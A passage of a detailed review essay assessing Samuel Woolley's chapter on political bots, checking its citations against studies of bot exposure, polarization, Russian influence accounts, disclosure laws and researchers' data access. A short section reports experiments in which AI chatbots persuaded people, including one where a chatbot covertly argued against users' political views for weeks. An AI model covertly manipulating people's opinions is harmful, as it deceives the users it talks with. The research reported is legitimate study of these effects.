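Politicians and journalists could take a bot's message much further than an ordinary user could. Woolley reports that powerful people often share bot-related content when it reflects their own views, citing Woolley and Guilbeault's *Computational Propaganda in the United States of America* (2017). Woolley and Guilbeault combined a qualitative study of how campaigns and their supporters used bots with an analysis of Twitter networks. They conclude that bots reached "positions of measurable influence" and affected the flow of information in 2016, and add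 that bots can influence political processes of global significance. A bot's position in a Twitter network is good evidence that it could spread messages, but it can't show that those messages altered a political process.

Errors in bot detection affect these exposure studies as well as the counts of bots. If many of the "bots" that people retweeted were actually human, the studies overstate the influence of automation.

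### The polarization experiment

Woolley credits Kramer, Guillory and Hancock with showing that exposure to Twitter bots with opposing views increased polarization. But the paper in his reference list, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014, which he dates to 2015), is about emotions on Facebook, not bots, Twitter or polarization.

That experiment ran for a week in January 2012 with 689,003 users. Kramer and colleagues showed one group fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and another group fewer containing negative words. They hid posts at random from comparison groups. The effects they found were tiny. For every thousand words in their own updates, people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word and 0.4 more negative words.

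Woolley's description instead fits an experiment reported in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018). That paper appeared in the same journal, which may explain the mix-up. The chapter's reference list omits it, so readers who look up the citation will find no support for the introduction's main experimental claim.

Bail and colleagues surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They then offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow a bot for a month, without saying what it would post. The bot retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the opposing political side. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the tweets.

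At the end of the month, Republicans who had received the offer were 0.12 points further right on a seven-point scale than Republicans who had not. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but by too little to distinguish from chance.

The study also gives a much larger estimate of 0.60 points for the 53 Republicans who answered every question correctly. This estimate in effect attributes the whole shift to those 53, as if the bot had no influence on someone who followed it but missed a question. The smaller figure is safer because it is an average over all 316 Republicans who received the offer, including those who turned it down.

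### What a paid experiment can say about covert bots

The experiment shows that a month of messages from political opponents can push some people's opinions in the opposite direction. A covert operator using such messages might therefore fail to convert opponents, but might still succeed if the aim was only to divide people.

Bail and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how often a covert bot would have such an effect. The experimenters paid people to follow the bot and remember what it posted, and they warn that Twitter users with no incentive might ignore opposing messages. Users can also block the sender. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* describes an experiment in which bots that appeared to be partisan followed users who had shared content from Fox News or MSNBC, and people blocked accounts from the other side. The bots in Bail and colleagues'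 experiment also relayed messages from prominent people and organisations, while a covert political bot may pose as a fellow voter.

Even the direction of the effect may depend on the setting. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts the Twitter result with a two-month Facebook experiment in which news from the other side reduced hostility between partisans. Both results could be right, because the Facebook result concerns hostility towards opponents, not positions on policy, and that experiment used news outlets as its sources.

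The evidence on people who encountered suspected bots without being paid to do so is observational. In *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres (2024) studied Twitter discussion of protests by the climate group Extinction Rebellion in late 2019. They compared 303 people who had replied to a suspected bot with 184 similar users who had not, over the 30 days before and after the reply. People who had replied to a bot tweeted more negatively afterwards. Those who had replied to astroturfing bots also tweeted more often, while those who had replied to other bots tweeted less.

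Their support for the protests did not change significantly. Seven percent of them switched sides completely, compared with 6 percent of the matched users, so studies need to measure tone and opinion separately. Even the change in tone is uncertain evidence of an effect, because people choose when to reply to a stranger. Someone who is becoming angrier about the protests may be more likely both to argue with a bot and to write negative tweets afterwards.

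### The studies cited for little effect

Woolley mentions studies with contrary findings, but his citations are again unreliable. He cites two works for the claims that digital disinformation has little effect on people's understanding of politics and that social media use has an insignificant correlation with polarization.

*Social media and fake news in the 2016 election* (2017), by Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, estimated how many false stories Americans had seen. The average American saw only a few, according to Badawy and colleagues' summary of the result. Allcott and Gentzkow also calculated that a single false article would have needed the persuasive power of 36 television campaign ads to change the outcome. This is a good reason to doubt that false stories decided the election. But the study did not measure whether the stories changed people's understanding of politics, and it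 was not about bots.

The other is *Detection of bots and cyborgs in Twitter* (2019), by Castillo and colleagues, which covers the 2017 presidential election in Chile. Woolley cites it a page earlier for the amount of automated traffic around one of the candidates. Finding automated accounts can't establish whether people who use social media are more polarized than people who don't.

The polarization claim matches *Is the Internet causing political polarization?* (2017), by Levi Boxell, Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, much better. The chapter's reference list includes this paper, but Woolley never cites it in the text, so he may have meant to cite it here. Boxell and colleagues found that polarization in the United States had grown most among the groups least likely to use the internet and social media, such as older people. That makes social media an unlikely main cause of the national trend.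 Social media could still have polarized the people who used it, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of bots.

Later research is less reassuring than Woolley's sentence. According to *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, most studies link heavier use of digital media to more polarization, and the studies designed to test causes mostly find the same. This finding covers digital media in general, of which bots are a small part.

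### Surveys linked to Russian accounts

Researchers came closer to measuring beliefs and votes by linking people's survey answers to their Twitter activity. *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact* (2020), by Bail and colleagues, did this for 1,239 Republicans and Democrats in late 2017. It found no substantial change over a month in six measures of political attitudes and behaviour among those who had interacted with the agency's accounts. Those most likely to interact with the accounts already had a strong interest in politics and mostly like-minded networks, which left little room for persuasion. But the study took place a year after the election, and a month may be too short to show a gradual effect.

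Eady and colleagues studied the 2016 US election in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023). They surveyed nearly 1,500 Americans repeatedly that year and checked which Russian posts could have appeared in their Twitter feeds. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and exposure was heaviest among strong Republicans. Users saw far more posts from American politicians and news organisations than from the Russian campaign. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

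This is the most direct evidence on the fourth step, and it counts against the idea that Russian tweets swung the election, but a survey of this size can't rule out a small effect. If half of 1,500 people had seen the posts, the two halves' vote shares would have to differ by about five percentage points to stand out from chance, or somewhat less after adjusting for earlier answers. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one point each. However, the posts mostly reached strong Republicans, who were likely to vote for him anyway.

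Both studies cover only one foreign campaign on one platform, and people ran many of its accounts by hand. A domestic campaign that used bots to push a topic into the news could affect people who never saw a bot's post, and neither study would detect that effect.

### Persuasion by chatbots

Language models can be far more persuasive in conversation than the effects in these Twitter studies suggest. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

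Covert persuasion had much less effect than open persuasion in an experiment with 3,160 people by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A chatbot secretly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. Secrecy may not explain the whole difference, because the open conversation was devoted to persuasion, while the chatbot could argue covertly only when the topic came up.

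A bot that amplifies posts is in a much worse position to persuade people than either chatbot. Someone who talks to a chatbot has chosen to pay attention, and the chatbot can ask what they think and answer their objections. An amplifying bot adds a like or a retweet to a crowded feed and gets no feedback on whether anyone noticed. It may still affect which topics trend, which a private conversation can't do directly.

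Political accounts run by language models fall between the two. They can argue with a stranger in the replies to a post, but the stranger hasn't asked for the conversation and can leave or block the account. The 21-point result is therefore a poor guide to what such accounts could achieve.

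## The research gaps it names and how later authors have used it

Woolley ends the chapter by calling for empirical research to guide law and policy, and for better investigative software for researchers, journalists and activists. He also asks for long-term studies of how political manipulation spreads and what effects it has, and for social remedies alongside technical ones.

Woolley's call for long-term studies addresses the biggest gap in the evidence, but it is vague. He hopes such studies will produce "more solid metrics" for effects as well as information flows. But the things he suggests measuring, such as automation, network structure, timing and the meaning of messages, all describe the flow. A researcher could track them for years without learning whether anyone had changed their mind. Woolley doesn't say how a study should measure effects, including whose opinions to record or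 whom to compare them with.

### Bot disclosure laws

Woolley asks researchers to work out how computational propaganda breaks existing laws, including those on campaign finance and voting rights. He had already started this work. *Amplify the Party, Suppress the Opposition*, which he and Monaco published in July 2020, a month before the chapter appeared online, discusses bots that spread misleading messages about voting. Such messages are a promising target for the law because a prosecutor can more easily prove that a polling date was false than that an account's owner meant to manipulate opinion.

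California already had a bot law by then, SB 1001, which took effect in July 2019. It bans using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity, if the aim is to deceive them about a message's content and so influence a vote or a sale. Operators can comply by clearly disclosing that the account is a bot. Unlike the bill that Gorwa and Guilbeault discussed, the final law doesn't require platforms to find or label bots.

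This law could leave out much of what Woolley describes. It covers accounts whose activity is entirely or almost entirely automated, so it may not cover a cyborg account with regular human input. It also requires an intent to deceive people about a message's content, so it may not apply to bots that only inflate a candidate's likes.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers AI systems rather than bots specifically. If a system interacts directly with people, the company providing it must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties.

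The Act's rules suit accounts run by language models better than they suit the bots of 2016, since a script that retweets on a fixed schedule probably isn't an AI system under the Act. The duty to disclose generated text also excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional capacity. That may exempt some of the ordinary citizens who, according to Woolley, had started using the tools of computational propaganda.

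Bulat and Hilbert (2024) write in *A Dynamical Systems Approach to Bots and Online Political Communication* that attempts at regulation largely fell short because bots are hard to identify and governments relied too much on platforms. The two works they cite for this date from 2018 and 2020, so they provide no evidence of how the AI Act is working and little about the effect of California's law.

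### Investigative software and access to data

Woolley imagined software that would search large datasets for patterns and help investigators identify who was behind a disinformation campaign. He thought bot detectors were becoming more effective, and cited Botometer as the leading example.

These tools depend on data from platforms, and researchers have since lost much of their access to it. In January 2021 Twitter gave academic researchers free access to its archive, with a limit of 10 million tweets a month. It ended free research access in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. The cheapest new plan that let researchers collect posts cost $100 a month at its launch and allowed 10,000 posts a month, and larger plans cost far more. Collecting the 20.7 million tweets in Bessi and Ferrara's study would take more than 170 years on the $100 plan, compared with about two months under the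 academic plan.

Botometer also lost its supply of new data. Its developers now offer an archive version, Botometer X, whose scores rely on data from before June 2023. It may still help with research on older discussions, but it can't assess accounts opened since then.

Pote (2024), in *Computational Propaganda Theory and Bot Detection System*, warned that changes to Twitter's interface could stop Botometer from working, and recommended tools that don't depend on one platform's data format. Such changes had already stopped Botometer from working when the review appeared in April 2024, although Pote still described Twitter's academic access as a recent improvement. Pote also pointed out that researchers had done little to follow bots from one platform to another, which is necessary to uncover a whole campaign.

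Journalists lost another source in August 2024, when Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta opened its replacement to academics and nonprofit researchers but not to most commercial newsrooms. Woolley had wanted journalists and activists, as well as researchers, to have good tools.

The EU's Digital Services Act offers a partial alternative. Since August 2023, the largest platforms have had to give qualifying researchers access to public data. Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to request data that platforms don't publish, by applying through a national regulator. Their research must help explain risks within the EU, so a study of only an American election might not qualify.

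Platforms may not provide data even when researchers have a legal right to it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### Measuring effects over time

Researchers could not measure effects from public posts alone, even with unlimited access to them. Pote notes that researchers can see accounts, followers, posts and retweets, but not how often people encounter misinformation. The EU's second procedure could help if it gave researchers records of what appeared in users' feeds. They could then survey the same users, with their consent, over several elections.

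People who see a lot of bot content may still differ in other ways from those who see little. A platform could avoid this problem by removing suspected bots' posts from the feeds of randomly chosen users and surveying them alongside a group with ordinary feeds. But like the surveys linked to Russian accounts, this experiment would miss any effect that reached both groups through the news.

Woolley's own later research has mostly addressed other questions. None of the journal articles from 2020 to 2024 on his CV has a title that suggests a long-term study of bots' effects. He did examine the role of the press in a 2020 book chapter with Persen, which covers how journalists think digital manipulation affects their reporting. Journalists can explain how a false trend gets into a story, but they may not know when one has fooled them.

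### Social remedies

Woolley ends the chapter by calling for social solutions, but he doesn't name any. An experiment he helped run suggests one possibility. In *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity*, Guilbeault, Woolley and Becker (2021) had online groups judge whether news was true. People made better judgments when they exchanged probabilities, such as a 70 percent chance that a story was true, than when they exchanged true-or-false verdicts. The method could help people assess a dubious story, but it wouldn't help them detect that bots had inflated the likes on a true one.

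Other researchers have considered changes to political debate and voting systems. *On the robustness of democratic electoral processes to computational propaganda* (2024) describes a mathematical model in which each voter starts with an opinion and is influenced by others with similar enough views. The researchers push voters towards the party in second place until the result changes. They measure robustness as the share of voters they have to push. If pushing 30 of 1,000 voters changes the result, the share is 3 percent.

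In the model, elections were harder to overturn when voters listened to people with very different opinions, and easier when the electorate was polarized. Proportional representation was generally the most robust of the four voting systems tested. The model reproduced the volatility of elections to the US House of Representatives, which suggests it is realistic. But it assumes that propaganda changes opinions, so it can't show whether bots change them. A robust result can also be unfair. In a close two-party race, gerrymandering made the outcome harder to overturn because it favoured one side from the start.

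### Woolley's change of direction

Four months after the chapter appeared, Woolley wrote that his focus had "shifted away from political bots". His December 2020 essay, *The evolution of computational propaganda*, draws on more than 80 interviews that he and his team had conducted over the previous year. They spoke to data brokers, political consultants, digital marketers and party technology staff, mostly in the United States but also in Brazil, India and Mexico.

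The interviewees still used bots to create an illusion of popularity, but they thought messengers whom the audience already knew or identified with were better at changing people's minds. American campaigns were paying "nano-influencers", with fewer than 10,000 followers, and "micro-influencers", with fewer than 25,000, to post partisan content. Many of these influencers did not clearly disclose the payments. Propagandists also recruited people to spread material in small groups on apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Political groups used phone location data to learn details such as which church someone attended, and then aimed messages at them.

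Interviews like these are good evidence of what campaigns tried but weaker evidence that it worked, because consultants have a reason to make their methods sound effective. One group told Woolley's team that it managed over three million small influencers during the 2020 election, which would be more than one for every 90 adults in the country.

The newer methods don't fit the chapter's categories well. A teacher who takes money to praise a candidate under her own name is neither a bot nor a sock puppet. In peer-to-peer texting, a volunteer presses "send" while software does almost everything else. Woolley says this kind of texting often exploits a gap in the law on automated texts, and he calls for stricter disclosure rules. California's bot law would help little in either case.

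Woolley's book *Manufacturing Consensus* (2023) keeps the chapter's central idea that campaigns can win real support by faking popularity, and develops his point that ordinary citizens can now run such campaigns. But he gives people a larger part, discussing partisan influencers and sock puppets alongside bots. He describes sock puppets as real people using false identities, which corrects the chapter's use of the term for automated accounts. Tech Policy Press says the book explores "the people behind modern propaganda campaigns".

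Woolley has since also studied generative AI. For *Political Machines* (2024), he and his colleagues interviewed people who worked in and around American campaigns about their use of it. In its profile of Woolley, the University of Pittsburgh now defines computational propaganda as the use of "automation, AI, and algorithms" in attempts to manipulate public opinion online. This definition is closer to the chapter's assemblage wording but still leaves out people, although the same sentence of the profile also mentions "coordinated armies of influencers". Woolley is still interested in beneficial uses, as his profile at the International Panel on the Information Environment includes digital tools that "enable democratic engagement".

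Language models could reverse part of the change Woolley described in 2020. Campaigns then needed people for friendly, personal conversations with potential supporters, but software can now hold some of them. A local teacher or religious leader whom the audience knows offline would be harder to replace.

### How later authors cite the chapter

Woolley's CV lists 4,028 Google Scholar citations as of December 2024, but that total covers all his publications, not just this chapter. The chapter is also easy to confuse with his 2016 article with Howard and the 2018 book they edited, since all three have "computational propaganda" in their titles. The cases below show how some authors have used this work, but they are too few to measure the chapter's influence.

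In their preprint, Bulat and Hilbert cite the chapter as part of a definition, for the statement that political bots "are used for malicious purposes". This is close to Woolley's own definition, but it leaves out his discussion of bots that serve democracy. They do mention harmless social bots, such as those that distribute news, but cite other authors for them.

They cite the 2016 article more often and for more purposes. They use it to support statements that political bots have attracted attention, that researchers have found bot propaganda in elections around the world, and that bots contribute to polarization. The last statement is a claim about effects, and the article is weak support for it because it is an introduction to a set of articles.

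### Bulat and Hilbert's own study

Bulat and Hilbert examined whether a whole discussion follows a different pattern when more bots are present, whereas most research on bots looks at their effects on individual users or how far their posts travel. They collected about 395,000 tweets with the hashtag #demdebate during the first Democratic primary debate of 2019. IBM software scored every tweet for anger, fear, sadness, joy and disgust. Bulat and Hilbert divided the scores for each emotion into four levels, which turned the tweets into five sequences, one per emotion, each using four symbols. They then cut these into 650 shorter sequences of 3,000 tweets each.

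They calculated two quantities for each sequence, both in bits. Remaining uncertainty (*h*) measures how hard it is to predict the next symbol even with full knowledge of the earlier ones. Predictive complexity (*C*) is the least information about the past that an observer needs to make the best possible prediction.

A sequence that alternates between A and B has *h* = 0 and *C* = 1. An observer who knows whether the last symbol was A or B, which is one bit of information, can predict everything that follows. A series of fair coin tosses has *h* = 1 and *C* = 0, because knowing the earlier results doesn't help predict the next one.

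An increase of one standard deviation in a sequence's average Botometer score went with an increase of about 0.15 standard deviations in complexity and 0.11 in uncertainty, after controls for the wording and timing of tweets. The figures for average word length were much larger, at 0.52 and 0.40.

This evidence is limited. The average bot scores ranged only from 0.024 to 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the study compares stretches of discussion that all had low scores. The 650 sequences come from only about 130 separate stretches, because the same tweets appear once for each emotion. Botometer scores also do not measure how many accounts were political bots in Woolley's sense. Even if bots made the emotions in a discussion harder to predict, that would not mean anyone had changed their opinion.

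In the preprint, Bulat and Hilbert argued that bots were more likely to have changed the discussion than the other way round. In the published version, *Quantifying Bot Impact* (2025), they leave the direction of causation open, because emotional or fragmented conversations may attract bots and outside events may affect both. They call for longitudinal and experimental research to settle the question. Woolley made a similar request five years earlier but did not mention experiments.

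### Citations of Woolley's earlier work

Some of the confusion over terms in the chapter also appears in work that cites Woolley's earlier publications. Pote takes the misleading-information definition of computational propaganda from Woolley and Howard's 2017 summary of country studies, and cites their 2016 article for the claim that political bots make up as much as 50 percent of all online traffic. Like some readings of Incapsula's figure, this claim confuses political bots with automated traffic in general.

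*Social Bots' Role in the COVID-19 Pandemic Discussion on Twitter* (2023) makes a similar mistake. It credits Woolley and Howard with the view that social bots imitate real users to manipulate public opinion, but in Woolley's terms that describes only political bots.
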